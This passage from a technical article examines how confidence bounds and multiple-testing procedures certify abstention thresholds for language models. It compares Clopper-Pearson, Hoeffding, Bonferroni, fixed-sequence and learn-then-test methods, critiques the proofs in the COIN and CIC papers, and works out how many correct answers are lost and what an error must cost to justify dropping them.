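For small targets, the Clopper-Pearson minimum is about 3/α at δ = 5%. Halving the target roughly doubles this minimum but quadruples Hoeffding's. Lowering δ has a smaller effect. At a 5% target, lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the Clopper-Pearson minimum from 59 to 90.

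With only the minimum number of accepted answers, even a threshold well within the target often fails. If the target is 5% and the threshold's true risk is 1%, the chance of no errors in 59 accepted answers is only 55%. With 500 accepted answers, the Clopper-Pearson bound allows up to 16 errors, and even a threshold with a true risk of 2% passes about 97% of the time.

These minimums can force the system to decline every question. With 500 calibration questions and a 5% target, any threshold that accepts fewer than 59 of them (about 12%) fails automatically. Looser thresholds accept enough questions but may let in too many errors. A few mistakes among the most confident answers can leave no passing threshold, even if one would have passed with a larger calibration set.

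Dong and Shinnou tested two versions of CIC, their confidence-interval method for question answering. They split the TriviaQA data 100 times and set δ-level bounds for seven language models. At a 5% target error rate, the Hoeffding version found no threshold on any split for six of the models, and it failed to find one on 52 splits for the seventh. The Clopper-Pearson version found a threshold on every split for four of the models, including Qwen2.5-14B, which was wrong 8.8% of the time when it answered everything. That model answered 62% of the questions on average with the Clopper-Pearson version but declined them all with the Hoeffding version.

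Dong and Shinnou attribute unattainable targets to the quality of the model and its uncertainty score rather than to a failure of the calibration procedure. Their own comparison suggests otherwise for Qwen2.5-14B, since both versions used the same model, score and data. An auditor who sees "target unattainable" should check which bound produced that result and how many accepted answers the bound was calculated from.

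Their results also suggest that thresholds that barely pass can be unreliable. On CommonsenseQA, the Clopper-Pearson version found a threshold for Vicuna-13B on only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average test error on those 14 was 5.5%, above the 5% target. This is probably partly because lucky calibration draws are more likely to pass. The pseudocode also keeps the loosest passing threshold without the correction that the paper's theorem requires, which may have contributed.

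A normal approximation avoids these minimums but can pass thresholds that are too risky. For δ = 5%, it adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the observed error rate. With no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bound is also zero and a single correct answer would certify any target. With 59 accepted answers and a 5% target, the approximation also passes a threshold with one error. A threshold with a true risk of 5% would then pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that the approximation often fell short of its stated confidence when the true mean was small, unless the sample was large.

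### From image classifiers to language models

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) already used the exact binomial bound to limit, with high probability, the selective risk of a trained image classifier that can abstain. Their algorithm sorts the calibration images by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each step it computes the exact bound, with δ divided by the number of steps. They call this bound the tightest possible in their setting and note that Hoeffding's inequality only approximates it.

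On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the reported result meets a 1% error target with 99.9% confidence at 79% retention, and the test error is 0.92%. The reported bound of 0.99% is hard to reproduce. The model accepted 78% of about 5,000 calibration images and got 0.79% of those wrong, which is roughly 31 errors in 3,900. With δ = 0.1% shared over 13 search steps, the exact bound for those counts is about 1.5%, so the threshold should have failed to meet the 1% target. Hoeffding's bound would be about 4.3%.

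In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended the approach from right-or-wrong errors to general losses, and from single answers to sets of candidates. A medical system might return several possible diagnoses, with a loss that depends on how serious it would be to miss the correct one. Their method limits the average loss, using the bounds described above. Enlarging a set never raises the loss, so a bound that holds at each setting separately is enough to choose a setting. That reasoning doesn't apply to abstention, because loosening the threshold can either raise or lower selective risk.

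Learn then test, first released in 2021 and formally published in 2025, removed the requirement that loss change in only one direction as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues treat "this threshold's risk is above α" as a hypothesis to reject. For general losses between 0 and 1, they use the Hoeffding-Bentkus calculation. For selective classification, they use the exact binomial probability of K or fewer errors at an error rate of α, which is the Clopper-Pearson test. In an experiment on the image collection ImageNet, they excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. With their settings of α = 15% and δ = 10%, 15 error-free answers are enough to pass, so the minimum of 25 was more than sufficient. With α = δ = 5%, 25 answers would be too few to pass even if all were correct.

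COIN, a later method by Wang, Duan and colleagues, also needs a floor of this kind. It defines its threshold as the loosest one that passes along with every stricter one. When scores are continuous, the strictest thresholds accept only one or two answers and can't pass, so no threshold meets the definition if it is read literally. An implementation therefore has to start from a threshold that accepts enough answers for a pass to be possible.

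In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied the exact bound to language models that judge other models' outputs. The judge picks the better of two responses, and it makes an error when it disagrees with the majority of human annotators (or with the one annotator, if there is only one). They estimated the judge's confidence by prompting it several times with examples of different annotators' preferences and averaging the resulting probabilities. The Clopper-Pearson bound then limits the rate of disagreement among the cases where the judge doesn't abstain.

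They also arrange judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small, cheap model, goes first, and the questions it declines go to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Each later judge is calibrated on the questions that the earlier ones declined, since those are the questions it will receive. With three judges, each gets a failure probability of δ/3. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it meets the target whenever all three do.

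Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries, with 500 calibration examples, a 10% limit on disagreement and δ = 10%. Their baseline set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, with no confidence bound. The baseline met the limit on 47.5% of 1,000 random splits, close to the half that sampling error alone would suggest. The cascade with the exact bound met it on 90.8%. Retention was 57.7% for the baseline and 55.7% for the cascade, but this difference doesn't isolate the bound's effect because the cascade also used different judges.

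COIN (AAAI 2026) applies the same reasoning to question answering. It bounds the selective risk of a single answer per question, using either the Clopper-Pearson or the Hoeffding bound. CIC (July 2026) bounds the same quantity with the same two methods and uses the same two text benchmarks. It mainly adds the three-category proof and a theorem for a list of thresholds fixed in advance.

Wang, Duan and colleagues offer the Hoeffding version as a faster alternative when there are many thresholds to check. The extra speed is unlikely to matter in most deployments, because calibration happens once and the exact Clopper-Pearson test needs only one binomial probability per threshold. The paper also reports that the Hoeffding version sometimes keeps more correct answers. This can't be an advantage of the bound itself, because any pair of counts that passes Hoeffding's test also passes Clopper-Pearson's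 at the same δ. The likely explanation is the paper's scoring rule, which gives a run zero power if its test error exceeds the target and so penalises Clopper-Pearson for operating closer to the target.

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) instead applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the failure rate of repeated sampling. The model generates several answers to each open-ended question, and a failure is a question for which none is correct. This rate covers every calibration question, so N is the size of the calibration set. The method looks for the smallest number of samples per question at which the bound is at most α. If the maximum allowed number isn't enough, it abstains on every question at that risk level.

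A second stage then removes high-uncertainty answers from each set, with its own limit β on how often it removes all the correct ones. The combined limit is α + β − αβ, or 14.5% when α is 5% and β is 10%. This limit does not bound selective risk, because a set that contains a correct answer may also contain wrong ones.

Wang, Fan and Wang say the combined limit holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets. But the second stage uses conformal risk control, which limits the error only on average over calibration sets, so it can't support a high-probability claim about one fitted filter. In their TriviaQA results for Llama-3.1-8B at those settings, the failure rate averaged 13.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the results are roughly normal, about a fifth of runs exceeded 14.5%, although some of that spread comes from the finite test set.

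## Searching many thresholds without losing the guarantee

An upper confidence bound fails with probability at most δ at a single threshold fixed in advance. Operators usually compute the bound at many candidate thresholds instead and keep the loosest one that passes. Each extra candidate adds another chance that a threshold that misses the target will pass by luck.

Suppose the target is 10%, δ is 5%, and the uncertainty score carries no information, so every threshold has the same selective risk, which we set slightly above 10%. Five candidates accept 29, 46, 61, 76 and 89 calibration answers, and the Clopper-Pearson test permits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors. Each candidate passes with probability just under 5%. If each had its own calibration data, at least one would pass about 22% of the time. Because they share calibration data, the actual figure is 11.5%, which is still more than twice the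 failure probability the user asked for.

### Why prediction sets escape the problem

Bates and colleagues can search many settings without correction because enlarging a set of candidate answers never raises the loss. They start from the largest sets and shrink them as long as the upper bound stays below α.

Let λ* be the setting where the true risk equals α. If the chosen setting has a true risk above α, its sets must be smaller than those at λ*, because risk only rises as sets shrink. The search must therefore have passed λ*, which means the bound failed there by falling below the true risk, α. λ* is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the calibration data, so the bound fails there with probability at most δ. Since a violation requires this failure, its probability is also at most δ, however many settings the search covers.

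Abstention differs from prediction sets in two ways. True selective risk can cross the target several times, so there may be no single boundary, and the measured error rate zigzags even when the true curve is smooth. A threshold can therefore fail while a looser one passes, as happens at a 20% target in the ten-question table. With prediction sets, the loss on each calibration example moves in only one direction as the sets grow, so the measured average does too. With the Hoeffding bound, the smallest set that passes is therefore the end of an unbroken run of passes.

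A rule that picks the loosest passing threshold can skip over such failures. The bound may correctly reject the boundary threshold but wrongly pass a looser one, so the argument about λ* no longer limits the chance of a violation. Bates and colleagues note that without monotone risk they would need a bound that holds at all settings at once.

### Learn then test

Learn then test treats the search as a multiple-testing problem. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe three steps:

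1. List the candidate thresholds, and for each one state the null hypothesis that its true risk is above α.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis. For selective risk, this is the Clopper-Pearson test's probability of so few errors at a true risk of α.
3. Apply a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of rejecting even one true null hypothesis, at δ.

Rejecting a hypothesis here means certifying a threshold. With 80 errors in 1,000 accepted answers and a 10% target, the p-value is 1.8%. That is low enough to certify a single threshold at δ = 5%, but whether it is low enough when searching many thresholds depends on step 3.

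The procedure returns a set of certified thresholds, which may be empty. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the set meets the target, so the operator can choose any of them, even by reusing the same calibration data. Operators usually choose the loosest, but they could choose the one with the best estimated balance of retention and cost.

A bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously allows a search over all of them without losing the guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues derived one and found it very conservative for their image-labelling problem until the calibration set reached around 100,000 examples. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) builds simultaneous bounds by bootstrapping (resampling the calibration data), but their guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

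### What the Bonferroni correction costs

The Bonferroni correction divides δ equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each test has a failure probability of 0.25%, and the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, 5%. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other and whatever the shape of the risk curve.

With 1,000 accepted answers and a 10% target, correcting for 20 candidates reduces the permitted errors from 84 (8.4%) to 73 (7.3%). A threshold with a true risk of 7% would pass a single test on about 96% of calibration sets, but the corrected test on only about 67%. For a true risk of 8%, the pass rate drops from 70% to 23%.

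The smallest sample that can pass with no errors also grows, from 59 accepted answers to 117 at a 5% target and from 29 to 57 at a 10% target.

Most of the reduction in permitted errors comes from the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to 20 lowers the limit by 11 errors, while going from 20 to 1,000 lowers it by only nine more, to 64. The Bonferroni correction is also more conservative than necessary here because it allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, whereas tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and tend to fail together.

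### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The operator orders the candidates, usually from strictest to loosest, before seeing the calibration labels. The operator then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every candidate that passed.

The first threshold in the order whose true risk is above the target passes its test with probability at most δ. The procedure stops at the first failure, so it can't certify this threshold or any later one unless this one passes. This is the same argument as for prediction sets, except that it doesn't need risk to be monotone. Risk at later thresholds can fall below the target and rise above it any number of times.

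In the example with five candidates, the procedure starts at the threshold that accepts 29 answers. That threshold passes in 4.7% of calibration sets, and in the rest the search stops without certifying any threshold. The chance of a violation is therefore 4.7% instead of 11.5%. In the worked case with 1,000 accepted answers, the threshold is still allowed the full 84 errors, however many stricter thresholds were tested before it.

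The weakness is that one failure ends the search. Suppose an operator has 500 calibration questions, a 5% target and 20 thresholds that accept 25, 50, 75 and so on. The first threshold accepts only 25 answers, fewer than the minimum of 59, so the procedure stops there and the system declines every question, although a threshold accepting 300 might have passed easily.

Starting at the smallest sample that can pass is not much better. A threshold that accepts 75 answers passes a 5% target only if all 75 are correct. If its true risk is 1%, that happens on 47% of calibration sets, so more than half of searches end at the first test. A threshold that accepts 200 answers can pass with up to four errors, and with the same true risk it passes about 95% of the time. But if the search starts there and the risk is already too high, it never tests the stricter thresholds that might have been safe.

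An operator who is unsure where to start can use several starting points and divide δ among them. The correction then depends on the number of starts, not on the number of candidates. With four starts, the worked case allows 78 errors. If one start fails, the others can still succeed.

Another option is to transfer failure probability from one candidate to the next. Each of 20 ordered candidates starts with an allowance of 0.25%. If a candidate passes its test, its whole allowance is added to the next candidate's, so if the first ten pass, the eleventh is tested at 2.75%. After a failure, the search continues, but the next candidate has only its own 0.25%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues include this as a special case of a method that moves allowances around a graph of hypotheses.

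The gain from these refinements depends on the data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues report large improvements over Bonferroni, but the improvement was modest in one of their comparisons, which labelled objects in images with a calibration set of 4,000. At a 50% target for false labels, the median image received six labels with fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni. In a simulation where risk was high at both ends of the range and met the target only in the middle, neither method certified any setting at a 10% target, even with 5,000 data points.

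### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search tests the middle threshold of the remaining range, then continues in the looser half after a pass or the stricter half after a failure. With 2,000 calibration questions it needs 11 tests, so each gets a failure probability of δ/11. In the worked case this permits 75 errors, slightly more than Bonferroni permits with 20 candidates, and the search can reach a much finer set of thresholds.

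| Search | δ for each test | Errors permitted in 1,000 (10% target) | Zero-error minimum (5% target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 5% | 84 | 59 |
| Fixed sequence, one start | 5% | 84 | 59 |
| Fixed sequence, four starts | 1.25% | 78 | 86 |
| Binary search, 2,000 questions | 0.45% | 75 | 106 |
| Bonferroni, 20 candidates | 0.25% | 73 | 117 |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 candidates | 0.005% | 64 | 194 |

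However, the proof has a gap. It adds up the failure probabilities of the thresholds the search visits as if they had all been fixed in advance, but only the middle threshold was. The others depend on earlier results from the same labels, and the search could have ended up at almost any of the 2,000.

The gap can be closed if true risk never falls as the threshold loosens and the candidates are fixed in advance. A search in which every test gave the right answer would follow a single path of at most 11 thresholds, and that path doesn't depend on the calibration data. If the real search leaves the path by failing a safe threshold, it moves to stricter thresholds, which are also safe. A violation can therefore begin only when an unsafe threshold on the path passes its test. Running each test at level δ/11 keeps the probability of this to at most δ.

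This repair fails when risk can dip and then rise again as the threshold gets stricter. A search that wrongly rejects a safe threshold may move to stricter ones that break the target, as the three-answer and four-answer thresholds do in the ten-question table. One of those could pass by luck, and the 11 tests don't cover it. A simple fix that assumes nothing about the risk curve is to correct for every threshold the search could visit, but this removes the advantage over Bonferroni.

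The pseudocode returns the last threshold visited and its bound, whether or not that threshold passed. An operator therefore has to check that the bound is below the target, or keep the last threshold that did pass. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method, with the same division of δ, to a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

### Choosing the grid and the order

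Both Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing need candidate thresholds that the calibration labels did not influence. An operator can space them evenly over the range of scores, but a poorly scaled score may put nearly all the answers between two neighbouring candidates. In one image experiment by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, all the scores lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so only nine of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds were useful until the researchers rescaled the score.

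A separate pilot set solves this. The operator can use it to place candidates at chosen levels of retention, find a promising starting point, or learn an order. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues learn an order for an object detector with three settings, where no order is obvious. They compute p-values on one part of the data, use them to lay out a path through the settings, and run fixed-sequence testing along that path on the other part. Wang, Ye and colleagues build a grid of L thresholds on one part and test each threshold on another, allowing each a failure probability of δ/L. They then pick either the passing threshold with the largest safety margin or the loosest passing one.

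Using some labels for a pilot can be worthwhile, even though it leaves fewer for testing. Suppose an operator has enough labeled examples that a threshold near the target would accept 1,000 of them. If a fifth of the labels go to the pilot, 800 accepted examples remain, and fixed-sequence testing with one start permits 65 errors, or 8.1%. Bonferroni with 20 candidates permits 7.3% on the full 1,000. The pilot is the better choice here as long as it finds a start that passes.

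With Bonferroni, a finer grid isn't always better. Twenty thresholds spread evenly over retention are five percentage points apart, so the best candidate is on average about 2.5 points short of where a continuous search would stop. A grid of 1,000 removes almost all of that loss but lowers the permitted error rate from 7.3% to 6.4%. If each extra five points of retention adds one point of selective risk near the target, the stricter correction lowers retention by about 4.5 points, which is more than the finer grid gains.

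Fixed-sequence testing has no such correction, but a fine grid can still end the search early. Each threshold has to pass before the next is tested, so a cluster of errors among the more confident answers can cause a failure at a threshold that a coarser grid would have skipped.

### What the proofs of COIN and CIC cover

Neither the COIN paper nor the CIC paper proves a guarantee for the search that it describes as its implementation.

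COIN defines its threshold so that every stricter threshold must also pass. Wang, Duan and colleagues say this removes the need for a Bonferroni correction because selective risk is "typically non-decreasing". But their theorem covers only the bound at a single fixed threshold. They state the guarantee for the threshold that the search selects without proving it, and the main text of the paper's longer version doesn't prove it either.

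The definition can be made valid without the assumption about risk. Requiring an unbroken run of passes is fixed-sequence testing, so the guarantee holds if the operator fixes a starting threshold in advance that is loose enough for a pass to be possible. But the implementation section describes a different rule, which selects the largest threshold whose bound is at or below α. The section doesn't mention the stricter thresholds and justifies the rule by "empirical near-monotonicity". This rule can select a threshold even when a stricter one fails, so it needs a correction that the paper doesn't apply.

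CIC's theorem is valid. Dong and Shinnou fix K thresholds before seeing the calibration outcomes, test each at δ/K, and prove the result by adding up the failure probabilities. Their pseudocode instead goes through every observed calibration score, computes the bound with the full δ, and keeps the last one that passes. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but it doesn't stop at the first failure, as fixed-sequence testing must to be valid.

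Dong and Shinnou justify their pseudocode by saying that risk is nearly monotone and tends to fall as the threshold increases. But under their definition of the threshold, a higher value accepts more uncertain answers, so risk would normally rise. Even perfectly monotone risk would not justify the pseudocode, because the measured error rate still fluctuates and each threshold past the boundary has its own chance of passing by luck. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee is cleanest for a grid fixed in advance, or with an extra data split or a correction for simultaneous testing.

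| Search rule | Corrects for the search? | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| COIN, definition | No | Unproved, but holds from a suitable start fixed in advance |
| COIN, implementation text | No | Unproved |
| CIC, theorem | Yes, δ/K | Proved for independent questions |
| CIC, pseudocode | No | Unproved |

The published results don't show how much this matters in practice. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA with a 10% target, CIC's Clopper-Pearson version had an average test error of 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the results are roughly normal, about one split in eight exceeded 10%. A valid rule with δ = 5% would produce about the same number, because a test set as large as the calibration set adds an equal amount of sampling error. The inflation is probably small when risk rises steeply past the target, since looser thresholds then have little chance of passing.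 It should be larger when the score is weak and many thresholds have risks just above the target, as in the example with five candidates.

An auditor can check an existing threshold in two ways. If the team recorded a starting point before calibration, the auditor can rerun the tests from there and see whether any threshold failed before the deployed one. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to test the deployed threshold on a fresh set of labelled questions. Because that threshold was fixed in advance, one test at the full δ is enough, and 84 errors in 1,000 accepted answers would still meet a 10% target. If it fails, the team can't try other thresholds on the same labels without correcting for that search.

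## Measuring how many correct answers are lost and what they are worth

Risk slack is the gap between a threshold's true error rate and the target. It isn't enough to determine how many questions the system declined unnecessarily. With two percentage points of slack, the system may have unnecessarily declined 3% of the questions or 30%, depending on how error-prone the answers just beyond the threshold are. Those error rates also determine whether the lost answers were worth having.

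### From risk slack to lost retention

Suppose the cautious threshold has retention r and selective risk R, and a looser threshold that uses up the whole target has retention r′ and selective risk α. The looser threshold accepts a band of extra answers, and a share m of those are wrong. As in Doku's condition for dips in the curve, the looser threshold's selective risk is a weighted average of R and m, so

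α × r′ = R × r + m × (r′ − r)

Replacing r with r′ − (r′ − r) and solving for the lost retention gives

r′ − r = (α − R) × r′ / (m − R)

Lost retention therefore equals the slack times the retention, divided by the difference between the error rate at the margin and the selective risk. This is exact when the retention is the looser threshold's, r′, and the error rate at the margin is the average error rate in the band, m. An operator who knows only the cautious threshold's retention, r, can instead multiply the slack by r and divide by m − α, which is also exact.

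With 1,000 accepted answers, a 10% target and δ = 5%, the Clopper-Pearson bound permits an observed error rate of 8.4%. If the threshold's true error rate is also 8.4%, the slack is 1.6 points. Suppose the looser threshold would answer 60% of questions. The loss of correct answers then depends heavily on m.

| Error rate in the lost band | Questions lost per 100 | Correct answers lost per 100 questions |
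|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| 12% | 26.7 | 23.5 |

When m is close to R, the risk-retention curve is nearly flat, so changing the error rate slightly requires a large change in the threshold. Most of the answers lost to that change are correct.

A conservative error bound loses fewer answers when the error rate falls quickly as the model abstains more. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model was wrong 23.6% of the time when it answered 98.7% of the questions, and 9.4% of the time when a stricter threshold reduced the share answered to 63.7%. The answers removed by the stricter threshold were wrong about 49% of the time. On average, the share of questions answered fell by about 2.5 percentage points for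 each point of reduction in the error rate.

If the model can answer every question and still meet the target, no threshold will raise its error rate to α, so the formula should use the model's overall error rate instead of α. If the curve crosses the target more than once, r′ should be the retention at the loosest crossing, and m should be the average over everything in between.

### What the two bounds cost in power

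Wang, Aniri and colleagues measured the loss in correct answers. They compared both versions of COIN with LEC, which loosens the threshold until the observed error count, plus a correction of one error, reaches the target. The experiment used seven language models and 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, split evenly into calibration and test sets 100 times, with δ = 5% for COIN. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, the average power was:

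| Target error rate | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no threshold | 11.9% | 19.6% |
| 10% | 27.0% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| 15% | 51.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| 25% | 80.5% | 82.6% | 84.7% |

Clopper-Pearson loses almost 40% of the correct answers that LEC accepts at the 5% target, and about 2.5% at the 25% target.

The number of accepted answers explains much of this difference. The model was wrong on 30% to 35% of questions, so at a 5% target LEC's threshold accepts roughly 700 of the 5,000 calibration answers. With 700 accepted answers, LEC permits 34 errors, Clopper-Pearson 25 and Hoeffding 2. At a 25% target, LEC's threshold accepts roughly 3,800 answers, and the limits are 949, 905 and 874. Clopper-Pearson therefore permits 74% as many errors as LEC at the 5% target and 95% as many at the 25% target.

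The gap varies between models too. At a 10% target, Clopper-Pearson has 86.8% power for Qwen2.5-14B and LEC has 88.3%, but for Vicuna-13B the figures are 13.8% and 25.0%. At 5%, LEC finds a threshold for Vicuna-13B with 4.7% power, and neither version of COIN finds any. According to an appendix to the paper, LLaMA-3.2-3B can't meet a 5% target under LEC, which contradicts the 19.6% power reported in the main results.

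A valid high-probability guarantee would probably lose more correct answers than these figures suggest, because COIN's implementation applies the full δ at every threshold it searches. In the example with 700 accepted answers, a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidate thresholds would lower the Clopper-Pearson limit from 25 errors to 19.

### LEC and learn then test with equal labels

In November 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues published a comparison that includes the correction. They ran both LEC's scan and learn then test on the same calibration labels, 2,738 for CommonsenseQA and 2,490 for TriviaQA, and repeated this over 100 random splits. For learn then test, they used the scores of separate questions to set 20 candidate thresholds. They tested each threshold with the exact binomial test at δ = 0.25%, for an overall δ of 5%, and kept the loosest one that passed. Runs with no passing threshold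 count as zero retention.

The results at a 10% target were as follows, with the error rate among accepted answers in brackets:

| Benchmark and model | Retention with LEC's scan | Retention with learn then test |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% (10.0%) | 64.7% (7.3%) |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 84.6% (9.9%) | 76.8% (7.6%) |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 65.1% (10.0%) | 55.1% (7.3%) |
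| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-32B | 76.3% (10.0%) | 66.9% (7.5%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% (10.0%) | 0.5% (7.5%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 38.7% (10.2%) | 19.1% (7.1%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 21.4% (10.3%) | 2.9% (7.4%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 26.4% (10.3%) | 14.7% (5.6%) |

For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, LEC's scan accepts 73.6 answers per 100 questions, and 10.0% of them, or 7.36, are wrong. Learn then test accepts 8.9 fewer answers, and 4.73 of those it accepts are wrong. So about 2.6 of the 8.9 dropped answers (29.6%) were wrong and 6.2 were right, after rounding. Learn then test's power, the share of the model's correct answers it accepts, is about 75%, compared with about 82% for LEC's scan.

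On TriviaQA, the same model's retention falls from 17.9% to 0.5%. The slack looks similar in the two cases, at about 2.5 points, but most calibration runs on TriviaQA must have found no passing threshold. Any passing threshold has to accept at least 57 calibration answers, or 2.3% of the questions, so an average retention of 0.5% means that at most about a quarter of the runs found one.

This happens because the model's most confident answers on TriviaQA are wrong too often. A threshold that accepts 18% of the calibration questions, or about 450 answers, passes the corrected test only if no more than about 6% of those answers are wrong. With a 5% target, LEC's scan kept only 2.6% of the questions, and 7.3% of those answers were wrong. The error rate therefore seems to rise from roughly 7% to 10% across the 18% of questions where the model is most confident, which is too high for almost any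 threshold to pass.

LEC's scan is used here to estimate the ideal threshold empirically, but it doesn't certify that threshold. On many individual draws, the error rate at its threshold exceeds the target, and a counterexample shows that even its guarantee on the average error rate can fail. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the error rate was more than two percentage points too high, so the extra answers LEC accepted there can't be counted as ones that learn then test lost unnecessarily. The estimate is more reasonable for CommonsenseQA with a 10% target, where LEC's average error rate almost exactly matches the target.

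All the models in both comparisons are small by late-2026 standards. Wang, Aniri and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Wang, Ye and colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion. The retention figures apply only to those models and benchmarks. With a more accurate model, the loss can nearly disappear at the same target. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong less than 5% of the time overall, and at a 10% target both rules kept more than 99% of the questions. The loss could return at a lower target.

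### The break-even price of an error

Whether the 8.9 dropped answers are a loss depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), bases the decision to answer on this comparison. In its usual form, given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, and the system should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c.

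For a deployed system it is often easier to set the value of a correct answer to 1 and the value of an abstention to 0, with an error costing L. Accepting an answer that has error probability q is then worth

(1 − q) − L × q

on average. This is positive when q is below 1/(1 + L), which is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + L). For a band of answers with error rate m, the break-even price is

L = (1 − m) / m

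or the number of correct answers in the band divided by the number of wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA this is 6.24 / 2.63, or about 2.4. If an error costs less than 2.4 times what a correct answer is worth, the system should have accepted the band. If an error costs more, declining the band was the better choice, even though the target allowed it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same arithmetic for grading. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 75% the penalty should be 3, but the paper prints 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects this error. The 2025 paper describes basing benchmark penalties on real harms as impractical, because the harms depend on the application and its users. An operator with a single application is in a better position to estimate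 them.

The break-even price for the same model falls as the target loosens:

| Target | Retention, LEC's scan | Retention, learn then test | Wrong answers dropped per 100 questions | Right answers dropped per 100 questions | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.3% | 44.0% | 1.5 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 73.6% | 64.7% | 2.6 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 87.5% | 79.6% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 93.0% | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

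At a 20% target, more than half of the dropped answers were wrong, so declining them was worthwhile even if an error did only as much harm as a correct answer did good. At a 5% target, the system gave up about seven correct answers for each error it avoided. Chow's analysis predicts this pattern. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the optimal error-reject curve equals the rejection threshold, so earlier rejections remove more errors than later ones.

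Weighing the harm of errors against the value of correct answers can also show that the risk target is wrong. Suppose an error does five times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The system should then accept answers until the error rate at the margin reaches one in six. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, that happens at roughly 56% retention, where the selective risk is about 5%. A 10% target is therefore too loose for this operator, and learn then test produces a net gain of about 6.9 units per 100 questions by dropping 8.9 answers. If the harm and the good are equal, dropping those answers is a net loss of 3.6 units.

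The calculation assumes that a declined question is worth nothing. If a declined question goes to a person who answers it at a net value of 0.5, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer at the 10% target drops from 2.4 to about 0.7. If declining does harm, for example because a user waits a day for a reply, a loss of 0.2 per declined question would raise the penalty to about 3.1.

The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is also subject to sampling error, because it is estimated only from the answers between the two thresholds. Each CommonsenseQA test set had 3,288 questions, with about 290 of them in the dropped band. From one such test set, a 95% interval for the band's error rate runs from about 24% to 35%, so the break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.1 times the value of a correct answer.

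The band's error rate should come from labelled answers, not from the model's stated confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which is optimal when the probabilities are correct, no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain estimation errors.

### Finding the cause

An operator who finds too much excess abstention can check six possible causes, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to test. The bound in Dong and Shinnou's theorem depends on the type of interval, δ, the number of candidate thresholds, and the accepted and wrong answers at each threshold. An operator who has recorded these can check the first three causes without new labels.

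In the CommonsenseQA example, about 1,900 of the 2,738 calibration answers are accepted near the target, and each point of slack lowers retention by about 3.3 points. At a 10% target, a single Clopper-Pearson test with δ = 5% allows 168 errors among the accepted answers (8.8%).

1. **Loose interval.** The sign is that a threshold fails under Hoeffding's bound but passes the exact binomial test with the same counts and δ. Hoeffding permits 136 errors here, which would cost about 5.5 points of retention compared with Clopper-Pearson.
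2. **Small δ.** The threshold passes at δ = 5% but fails at the value in use. Lowering δ to 1% reduces the limit to 159 errors and costs about 1.6 points of retention. Going to 0.1% reduces it to 150.
3. **Multiplicity.** The threshold passes at the full δ but fails once δ is divided among the candidates. With 20 candidates the limit is 153 errors, which costs about 2.6 points of retention.
4. **Few accepted answers.** The observed error rate is well below the target, but the bound is still above it even with an exact test and a single candidate. With 475 accepted answers instead of 1,900, the limit is 36 errors (7.6%), so the gap to the target doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 points.
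5. **Data splitting.** The team has many more labels than the final test used. If half of the labels went to another purpose, 950 accepted answers remain, and the limit is 79 errors (8.3%).
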